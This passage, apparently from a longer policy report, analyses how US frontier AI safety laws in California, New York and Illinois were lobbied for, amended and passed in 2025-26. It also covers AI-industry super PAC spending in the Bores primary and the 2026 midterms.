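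Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, created and runs Public First, a network meant to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and said that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Sledge reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

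Anthropic's restriction matters less than it appears to, because if the company pays for public education, other donors' money can go to campaigns. Still, Public First is not simply a front for Anthropic. Carson told Newsday (2026) that he had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the total had passed $80 million by the end of June.

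Both networks' backers say they want to keep America ahead. In its July announcement, Anthropic called the American lead "tenuous" and asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips. It also asked for action against distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. These measures would directly burden Chinese developers, whereas Leading the Future wants to help American developers by removing burdens on them.

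Anthropic also said that transparency rules are not enough and that governments should ultimately be able to block dangerous models. Giving governments that power would cost Anthropic far more than SB 53 does, which makes it harder to argue that the company only supports laws it already follows. But if the stricter rules applied to smaller developers, the accusation of regulatory capture would become more serious.

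### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. According to Newsday, the group had opposed his original bill but accepted the amended version that became law. It was still spending millions against him. Kovacevich said these groups want to send a signal to other politicians, in this case that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

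In Newsday's account, the group's public case against Bores had little to do with China. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said that Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funded were spending millions to send Bores to Congress. Bores's opponents took up the theme. Jack Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores replied that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who didn't.

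Bores's opponents spent first, but his supporters eventually spent far more. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported $1.1 million in spending against him and an initial $450,000 for him. By June the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged about $3.5 million for Bores. Larsen said he was reacting to "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives final figures of $19.26 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him. Sledge's total is $21.3 million, probably because he counts only the two main networks, not allies such as Larsen.

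Bores lost on 23 June, with 35.0 percent of the vote to Micah Lasher's 39.1 percent. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* calls the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. But Lasher had also supported the RAISE Act. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported that Lasher promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

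It is not clear that the money decided the race. Lasher had been the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million behind him. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". If Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators away from AI regulation, the result was ambiguous, because although Bores lost, he attracted more than twice as much money as his attackers spent, and the candidate who beat him agreed with him about AI.

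### The November elections

By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, about two-fifths of it on Bores's race. They then pulled back, and Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers attributed this to public hostility to AI.

The remaining spending achieved little. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counted $250 million in combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs and found that most of what they spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

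Voters in the 2026 midterms were probably not judging the race objection. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. Even Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), writing in *AISN #85* for the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, thought it unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results. In a poll they cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more said the same about the cost of living and government corruption.

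## New York's RAISE Act, signed in 2025

In June 2025 New York's Legislature passed a frontier AI bill that was tougher than the final version of California's SB 53. No frontier developer appears to have publicly supported it, and Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 three months later, criticised it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December, after legislators had agreed to replace most of its text with a version of California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed it. California's bill had been both mild and supported by a dissenting developer. New York enacted its law without a dissenting developer, which suggests that mildness mattered more.

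### The bill as passed in June

Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), Bores initially wanted laboratories to have a safety plan, get it reviewed by outsiders, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. Legislators dropped the outside audits and the whistleblower rules before the vote. Bores's office thought New York's labour law already covered most of the whistleblower section. Both chambers passed the rest on 12 June.

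The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training computation. Before releasing a model or using it beyond development and testing, they had to write a safety framework, publish a redacted copy and put safeguards in place. They also had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from a serious crime that a model committed without meaningful human involvement.

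The sponsors' bill went further than the final text of SB 53 on most of the points companies cared about, although SB 53 was still changing in June and the sponsors could not have compared the two. Their bill banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It selected developers by spending, not revenue, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that this could have covered Safe Superintelligence, a startup from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that trains models but has little to sell. Developers had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and had to report some events that revealed a danger before anyone was hurt, such as a theft of model weights. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 was stricter in a few places, including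 its whistleblower protections.

One clause, aimed at Chinese developers, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing cost more than $5 million. Legislators included it so that New York's rules would cover companies like DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky, who reported for Transformer on the governor's rewrite of the bill. It might not have worked. A company that had distilled a single model for $6 million would have owned a frontier model but fallen far short of the $100 million in total spending that triggered the bill's duties. New York would also have had as much trouble as California in collecting a fine from a company in Hangzhou. Still, the sponsors had tried to make the burden less one-sided, and their opponents had proposed no way to do so.

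### The trade associations' letters

Eight organisations and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, signed a joint letter to legislative leaders on 12 May. The R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025) gives the text. The signatories, who included the Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and CCIA, objected to annual audits, to liability for what other people did with a model, and to the possibility that developers would need approval before a release. They warned of "undermining New York's leadership position", citing the state's more than 2,000 AI startups, including 35 "unicorns" that had together raised over $17 billion. They mentioned harm to innovation "nationally" but did not mention China or any other foreign country.

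Some of the letter's objections were out of date within a month. It had objected to audits and to fines based on a company's computing budget and headcount, and the bill that passed had neither. The signatories also said the bill would reach developers nationwide, wherever they were based. If so, a developer would gain nothing by leaving New York, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's concern for the state. The harm they described was that companies might withhold their newest tools from New Yorkers, which would hurt the state's consumers but not help China.

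The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source AI developers, wrote on 10 June that its members could not lead in a "deeply competitive global marketplace" under such obligations. The rest of its argument concerned the effects on New York. Developers of open models, fearing liability for misuse, might forbid New York companies to use their models, and those companies would have to pay for a substitute or make do with older models. The bill limited this risk by making a developer liable for another person's misuse only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor and the misuse was foreseeable and preventable. The Alliance had already noted, correctly, that these concepts were untested.

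NetChoice came closest to making the China race argument. In one sentence of Hedger (2025), *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, its policy director told Hochul that "as other nations move forward with more pragmatic AI governance" the bill risked "ceding American leadership" and harming national security. He did not name China, and he claimed that other nations were regulating more sensibly, not that they were unregulated. The only foreign system he described was the European Union's, which he thought worse. Most of his letter was about inconsistent state laws, liability and free speech.

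The Chamber of Progress and CCIA also called for a veto, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*, and the Chamber of Progress said the bill would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups. The National Law Review reported that Tech:NYC, a New York trade association that represents Google and Meta, wanted a veto too. About thirty investors had made similar arguments in May.

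China came up in the political campaign over the bill, as it had in the fight over SB 1047. In November the super PAC Leading the Future said that the bill would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". The American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, had spent at least $300,000 by October on fighting AI regulation in New York. Its advertising focused on local themes, and Transformer describes advertisements about startups and "thousands of New York Tech jobs". When the bill passed, Gounardes cited the use of American models for surveillance in China as one of the reasons for safeguards, in a statement on the New York State Senate site.

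### Jack Clark's objections

Jack Clark of Anthropic listed the company's concerns on X in June, after the bill had passed. He said key definitions were too broad or unclear for developers to know how to comply. He thought the definition of a safety incident, combined with the 72-hour deadline, would produce a flood of unnecessary reports that distracted from real problems. He also worried that the state might punish a company before giving it a chance to correct a deficient plan, and he called multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations "a real risk to smaller companies". He thought state bills should stick to transparency. He did not ask for a veto, and none of his objections concerned China.

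Bores replied that the bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing, and he accused Clark of repeating the lobbyists' false claim about startups. He said courts generally reserve maximum fines for severe violations. The 72-hour deadline matched an existing rule for cyber incidents in the financial industry, and a developer needed to send only a short initial report. He argued that a guaranteed chance to correct violations would leave the attorney general unable to enforce the law effectively.

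Bores had the stronger argument about small companies, except that a developer like Safe Superintelligence could have few staff and little revenue and still be covered, and a $10 million fine would hurt it more than it would hurt Google. Clark had a stronger case on definitions. Reportable incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", which could describe a great deal of what AI agents do. The incident also had to show an increased risk of critical harm, but a company would have had three days to decide whether it did.

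Clark's position weakens the accusation that Anthropic is pursuing regulatory capture, because a company trying to burden its smaller rivals would not normally complain on their behalf. But it doesn't disprove the accusation, because every change he wanted would also have lightened Anthropic's duties, and arguing for small companies attracts more sympathy than arguing for a large one.

Anthropic's reputation made his criticism more useful to the bill's opponents. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quoted it and noted that Anthropic had been "openly supportive of regulation". It was fair to give the criticism more weight for that reason. A legislator who counted Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 as evidence that a transparency law was bearable should also have counted its criticism as evidence that the June bill had real defects.

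Not all the developers had been hostile in private. Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft in 2024 and a second that December, and that some offered "very substantive engagement". He was angrier with Californian venture capital groups, which he said had declined to suggest edits and then spent money to kill the bill. But this private engagement gave Hochul no public statement from a developer to weigh against the trade associations' letters.

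### The governor's rewrite

A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators change it through a second bill, known as chapter amendments. Hochul waited almost six months, then sent the RAISE Act back on 9 December. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported, citing people who had seen the document, that the bill's entire text was crossed out and replaced almost word for word with SB 53's language. One of Lapowsky's sources summed up the governor's message as "Take it or leave it".

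Legislators accepted California's text as the base and negotiated for additions over the following ten days. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the result.

| Provision | Bill passed in June | Hochul's proposal | Agreed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as Hochul's proposal |
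| Distilled models | Count as frontier models above $5 million in computing cost | No special rule | No special rule |
| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the deadline starts | Knowledge or reasonable belief | Only once an incident has definitely occurred | Determination or reasonable belief |
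| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors also won two changes of wording, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). A framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each risk, whereas the governor's version required it to describe how the company "approaches" them. A company would find it somewhat harder to meet the new requirement with general statements.

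The sponsors kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, but the agreed text removed many of the events to which it would have applied. The text adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires that someone has already been harmed. The June bill would have required a report on stolen model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the agreed text requires one only if the theft led to death or injury.

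New York's law adds costs that California's does not. Large frontier developers must file a statement naming their major owners and contact people, renew it every two years, and share the expenses of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The office can also write new reporting rules. The filing is routine, and the office's charges to developers are unlikely to be large yet, since it announced its first full-time employee only in September 2026. The cost of any new rules is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the office will use that power.

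Judged by the race objection, the rewrite had mixed results. It reduced the cost to American developers but dropped the clause meant for DeepSeek, and one of Lapowsky's sources complained that Hochul's team "just let China off the hook". City & State points out that the switch to a revenue threshold also favours Chinese developers, which generally earn less. A Chinese conglomerate with revenue above $500 million, such as Alibaba, would still have the main duties if it trained a large enough model and operated it in New York. But the version the industry preferred was less likely to cover a specialised Chinese laboratory, and nobody who had warned about China appears to have objected.

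### Why Hochul rewrote the bill

Hochul's approval message gave a reason unrelated to China. She wrote that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The message also lists what legislators had agreed to, such as standardised criteria for safety frameworks. Her complaint resembles Clark's about unclear definitions, but it can't be traced to Anthropic because NetChoice and the AI Alliance had also called the bill vague. The complaint also explains only part of what she did, since a lack of specificity is a reason to define terms more precisely but not much of a reason to cut the maximum fine by 90 percent.

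Lobbying is another possible explanation. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that technology lobbyists had argued for uniform state bills so that companies knew what to expect. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, noted that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had recently held fundraisers for Hochul, and that a Tech:NYC representative had said the group wanted a text closer to California's. But Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's and that the governor went further than the group had asked. One of them thought Leading the Future's attack on Bores that week had scared Hochul. The bill's supporters had raised money for her too, including $250,000 at a fundraiser held by Bores. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations had no effect on her decisions.

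Hochul also faced pressure to sign the bill as the Legislature had passed it. On 12 December a group of parents, some of whom had lost children to harms they attributed to chatbots and social media, asked her to do so in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2025) published. The bill did not deal with those harms, but the letter shows how much a veto might have hurt her politically.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, a week after President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order may have made California's text more attractive, because two large states with matching rules are harder to describe as a patchwork. Hochul made a similar point in a statement quoted in Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, saying the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states".

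Gounardes, one of the act's sponsors, told City & State that it was "the strongest law in the country", and Bores, the other, said the negotiations had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Gounardes answered the economic argument in general terms, saying that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds". Neither sponsor claimed that a developer's support had helped them. Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

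### The companies' support at signing

OpenAI and Anthropic both told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said he still preferred a single federal standard but called the pairing of New York's law with California's "a big step in the right direction". Tech:NYC, which had urged a veto that summer, thanked Hochul and described the alignment with California as "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025).

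Tech:NYC's support clearly followed the weakening of the bill. Anthropic's probably did too, since the rewrite largely resolved its complaints about unclear definitions and rules that went beyond transparency. OpenAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the June text, so any change of mind is harder to document. The three organisations' statements at signing are therefore not evidence of support for the stricter bill, and a legislator in another state could not fairly cite them as proof that a release ban or a $30 million fine would be harmless.

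The statements are better evidence about the provisions that New York added. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report incidents, and Clark criticised the 72-hour deadline again in June 2025. The final law kept 72 hours and gave companies no guaranteed chance to correct violations, but Anthropic supported it. Either the short deadline was always a minor nuisance, or it became one when the list of reportable incidents shrank.

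In his August letter on SB 53, Lehane told Newsom that Chinese companies would benefit if American ones faced "inconsistent standards". New York's law differs from California's in its deadline, fees, registration and maximum fines, yet in December Lehane praised the combination of the two laws and, in the remarks Andrews quoted, did not mention China. If small inconsistencies between two large states threatened America's lead, he had good reason to say so then. He could reply that he had objected to serious conflicts between state laws, and that Hochul had removed them.

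### What the California law changed

SB 53 probably helped the RAISE Act more than any company's dissent did. It gave Hochul a text that another governor had signed in September and that several frontier developers had accepted. No frontier developer had broken with the industry over the June bill, so she could not have relied on a dissenter to discount the trade associations' warnings.

California's law, SB 53, made New York's easier to comply with, because most of the documents that developers were about to owe California would also serve for New York. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act. For such a company, a second law with nearly the same duties adds little work. Lapowsky reported that copying SB 53 would be "largely redundant", apart from giving New York's attorney general the power to punish violators, and one of her sources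 saw little difference between signing the governor's version and vetoing the bill. In the amended act's findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had already adopted published frameworks as an industry best practice.

The overlap with California's SB 53 shows that New York's law would add little to any handicap in the race with China, but not that SB 53 itself imposed none. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so in December there was no experience of it in force. The redundancy argument also works only when a state copies an existing law. Any further duties need their own defence, and supporters of the June bill found the industry citing SB 53 as a reason to go no further. One of Lapowsky's sources said that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling".

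Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have contributed indirectly to the RAISE Act, if it helped produce the law that Hochul copied. But there is little evidence that it swayed Newsom, and any influence on New York would be even more indirect.

The companies' acceptance of the law did not end the China argument in Washington. In September 2026 Hochul named Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company, as deputy director of the state's new AI oversight office and accused Trump of an "abdication of responsibility". *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) quotes a White House official's reply that conflicting state laws would undermine "our ability to lead in the global AI race". The official was describing state laws in general, and New York's was by then one of the least conflicting. Hochul also said that the state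 could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would test the limits of the companies' support. Large developers have been able to register since 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and the attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the law from January.

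## Illinois's SB 315, signed in 2026

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law and the first to make developers hire outside auditors, a requirement that legislators had removed from both the California and New York bills. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, and the House passed it 110 to 0. Its passage is probably weak evidence that developers' support can defeat the China race argument, because that argument seems hardly to have come up in Illinois and the bill would probably have passed without the companies. Their support may have had more effect on the law's contents.

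### What Illinois added

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes its definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's law. Its deadline for reporting incidents and its fines match New York's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside compliance audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
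| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Filing a statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Every two years | Every year |
| What a framework must describe | How the company "approaches" each risk | "In detail", how it "handles" each risk | How the company "approaches" each risk |
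| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for most duties, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has followed its own safety framework and met the law's publication duties. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict viewing to its own premises and forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

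The audit under SB 315 checks compliance and does not independently evaluate how dangerous a model is. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, says in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could promise to do four things, do all four, satisfy the auditor and still release something risky. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) adds that several laboratories make commitments too vague to audit, such as writing that they "may" ask outside experts for input. Legislators could have reduced that problem by using New York's wording on frameworks, but they kept California's softer version.

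Illinois went further than California in protecting whistleblowers. Its rules for safety staff are similar, but it also amended its general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of SB 315 in good faith. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that the act bars local governments from making their own rules, so Chicago can't add its own frontier AI law.

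A developer can comply with SB 315 by following federal rules, but only if those rules require equivalent incident reports and outside audits. The voluntary federal agreement that OpenAI had wanted California to accept would not be enough.

### The audit and the race objection

The audit requirement comes closer to a unilateral handicap than anything in the other two state laws. It imposes a recurring cost and goes beyond what leading developers were already publishing. American developers will pay that cost, but most Chinese developers probably won't, because the law has the same revenue threshold and enforcement problems as New York's.

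The handicap is probably small, though. The audit is annual and isn't tied to a release, so no model has to wait for an auditor's approval. The shortage of auditors that New York investors had feared might put a company in breach of the Illinois law, but it would not stop the company from releasing a model. A first fine for skipping the audit could not exceed $1 million. The frameworks and audits also don't begin until 2028, and Congress may have overridden the state laws by then, so a company could support the audit in 2026 knowing it might never have to pay for one.

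### Two weeks in the legislature

Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. They announced it on 13 May, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. They used a bill already before the Senate, and Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records that a floor amendment replaced its entire text. The Senate passed the new version 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it six days later.

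OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favour of SB 315. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the bill's audits. Its representative Ninia Linero told a Senate committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. TechNet was not speaking for OpenAI or Anthropic on this point, whether or not they are members. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress made a similar complaint.

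The complaint had some merit when the bill first appeared. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, said in committee that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Amendments then specified who could act as an auditor and what the report had to contain, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor. There is still no agreed standard for a good safety framework, which is a serious problem for evaluating how dangerous a model is but a smaller one for an audit that mostly compares what a company did with what it promised. Didech told reporters, in a story carried by Rewind 93.5, that House lawyers and a working group had looked into whether competent firms existed and found small specialist firms and large international accountancies, so he was "comfortable keeping it in the bill".

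Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers. He gave no figure in the remarks Capitol News Illinois published, and he was wrong about who would pay, since only large frontier developers need an audit. The law's fines also apply only to them. Kudon also said $500 million in revenue was "actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry, but a company with that revenue can afford an auditor.

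He had a better point about startups that adapt other companies' models. The law counts the computation used in both a model's original training and its later modification, so a small firm that adapts a very large open model might qualify as a frontier developer. It would then have to send the state a short transparency report and notify it of any serious incident, which is inconvenient but much less burdensome than an audit.

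Nobody mentions China in Capitol News Illinois's accounts of the hearings. Somebody may have raised it without being reported, but it can't have been central to the opponents' case. Kudon instead argued that the audit broke a principle of "three states all following the same framework". This is a mild form of the patchwork argument, since it accepts that three states would have such laws. Even the group most hostile to state regulation did not claim, in these reports, that the bill would make America lose the race.

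In June, after both votes and before the signing, Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump still thought letting states add their own rules was too risky in the race with China. He had already ordered the federal government to challenge state AI laws, so Illinois legislators voted for the bill knowing that the White House disapproved of laws like it.

### The liability bill

A month before SB 315 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for a catastrophe unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly. According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the bill covered incidents that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage, including through biological or nuclear weapons. In return, the developer had to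 publish a safety plan, but the bill gave the state no means of enforcing it.

Legal experts sharply criticized the bill. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind is typically irrelevant in law when it does something highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said the bill offered "near total protection" in exchange for very little. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

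Anthropic supported another bill, SB 3261. It would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 went against its own interests more than its endorsement of SB 53 had. The bill's liability shield would have protected Anthropic as much as OpenAI, and liability is the part of a frontier AI law most likely to be expensive. The opposition was also consistent with the liability for poor frameworks that Anthropic had proposed in California in 2024. But experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic probably gave up little by opposing it. Its support for SB 3261 might have helped it against its main rival, because liability for harm to children would fall most heavily on the company with the largest consumer chatbot.

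OpenAI soon retreated. In written testimony from May, which Transformer obtained for *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" and said the company had backed SB 3444 for other reasons. That explanation is hard to accept in full, because a spokesperson had praised the bill's approach in April, and Munis reports no reservation about the shield, which was the main thing the bill offered developers. Transformer's *AI’s next big blue battleground* had also noted in March that the bill closely resembled an idea Chris Lehane had floated.

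SB 315 omits what each company had backed in April. It contains neither a liability shield nor the child protection rules of SB 3261. It leaves existing remedies in place but gives victims no new right to sue.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In August 2025, while lobbying Newsom over SB 53, OpenAI warned of "a patchwork of state rules", PYMNTS reported. Nine months later, it was asking Illinois to pass a state law. OpenAI called the new strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that if Congress won't set a national standard, enough large states can pass matching laws to create one in practice, which Congress can then adopt.

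Niedermeyer told a Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still best placed to lead on safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could "create a de facto national direction of travel". Legislators liked the idea. According to Dougherty, they estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's population and 40 percent of its AI market.

The change is only partly a reversal. Lehane's 2025 complaint was mainly that laws were inconsistent, and a company that really worries about that should welcome consistent ones. But he did give up his request that European or federal commitments count in place of a state's own requirements, and he accepted a mandatory audit.

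Lehane's account of the strategy is harder to reconcile with SB 315's audit requirement. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), written nine days after the signing, lists three core elements that states should share: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. No state required independent audits when SB 315 was announced. Kudon had a point that Illinois was departing from the common template, and OpenAI responded by adding audits to the template. Lehane then warned the next states against "policy creep", which made the Illinois law an upper limit as well as a model.

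Gizmodo described the strategy less generously, as an effort to make the patchwork as favourable to OpenAI as possible. Both descriptions can be true, because three similar and fairly light laws spare OpenAI from writing three sets of documents and also give Congress a light text to copy. Lawyers disagree about whether the laws amount to a common standard. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the three states have effectively created one, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork".

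OpenAI still argues from competition with other countries, but it now uses that argument to support the state laws. Lehane writes that a de facto national standard is the best way to keep the United States ahead in innovation, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of American AI abroad. He doesn't mention China. OpenAI has therefore dropped the claim that a state frontier AI law in itself helps foreign rivals, but it still claims that fifty different laws would. It has not softened its position on national security in the same way, as Lehane still wants federal experts, not states, to test the models.

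### What the sponsors and the governor said

Pritzker presented the law as a check on the industry, even though some companies supported it. When the House passed the bill, he wrote that Illinois was "leading the nation in holding Big Tech accountable", according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). At the signing, which Anthropic representatives attended, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profited from having no regulation, but he also said that guardrails could benefit both industry and the public.

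The announcement from Edly-Allen's office included praise from Fernandez, who said Anthropic was proud to have been "the first AI lab to support this bill". But in the remarks that reporters published, neither sponsor cited company support as a reason to pass the bill. Didech relied more on what the companies had revealed about their products. He alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had described as too dangerous to release to the public. Wisor had told senators that three leading developers had found in their own tests that their models could give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon.

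### What a near-unanimous vote can show

Democrats hold 40 of the 59 seats in the Illinois Senate and 78 of the 118 in the House, enough to pass the bill without Republican votes. They also had reason to support it. In a February poll commissioned by the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, 85 percent of Democrats and independents in Illinois wanted legislation on catastrophic risks from AI, and nine in ten opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Both groups campaign for such laws, so the poll may be biased toward their position, but the margins are large.

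Near-unanimous votes were also common that spring. Governing lists other AI bills that the Illinois Senate had passed, including one on chatbot users at risk of suicide (57 to 0) and one requiring businesses to tell callers when they are talking to a machine (56 to 1). SB 315, with five votes against it, was more contested than most of them. Only a bill on software that helps landlords coordinate rents drew substantial opposition, passing 34 to 21.

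Industry money does not seem to have frightened legislators much. In March, Transformer reported that a Meta-funded committee had spent more than $560,000 on four candidates in Illinois state races, one of whom won. Anthropic's employees had given $11,200 to state campaigns, about half of it in a single donation to Didech. People who listed Google as their employer had given over $137,000, though $50,000 of that went to a candidate for mayor of Chicago.

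The bill would very probably have passed without OpenAI or Anthropic, but the audit requirement might not have. It is the one major provision that failed in both earlier states, and in Illinois the trade associations attacked it without help from the two best-known developers it covered. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says it "didn't hurt" that a key voice suddenly changed its mind and backed the effort, which must mean OpenAI. Requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency helped shape the amendments.

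Didech credits the research into auditing firms, however, and the later start date made the provision easier for everyone to accept. The companies also faced another Illinois bill, SB 3502, which would have let people bring class action lawsuits against AI developers. Its sponsor told Transformer that she hoped the fear of being sued would slow developers down. By comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic found a yearly audit against a framework they had written themselves attractive.

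The Republican votes are harder to explain by party or by polling of Democrats and independents. At least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives voted for the bill, against the known wishes of a Republican president who says state rules endanger the lead over China. Support from OpenAI and Anthropic may have made that easier, since it is awkward to argue that a law will cripple companies that asked for it. But Curran's stated worry was the quality of the auditors, which the amendments addressed. Illinois Republicans also voted for most of the other AI bills that month, regardless of the White House's position.

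## The Massachusetts evaluation proposal of 2026

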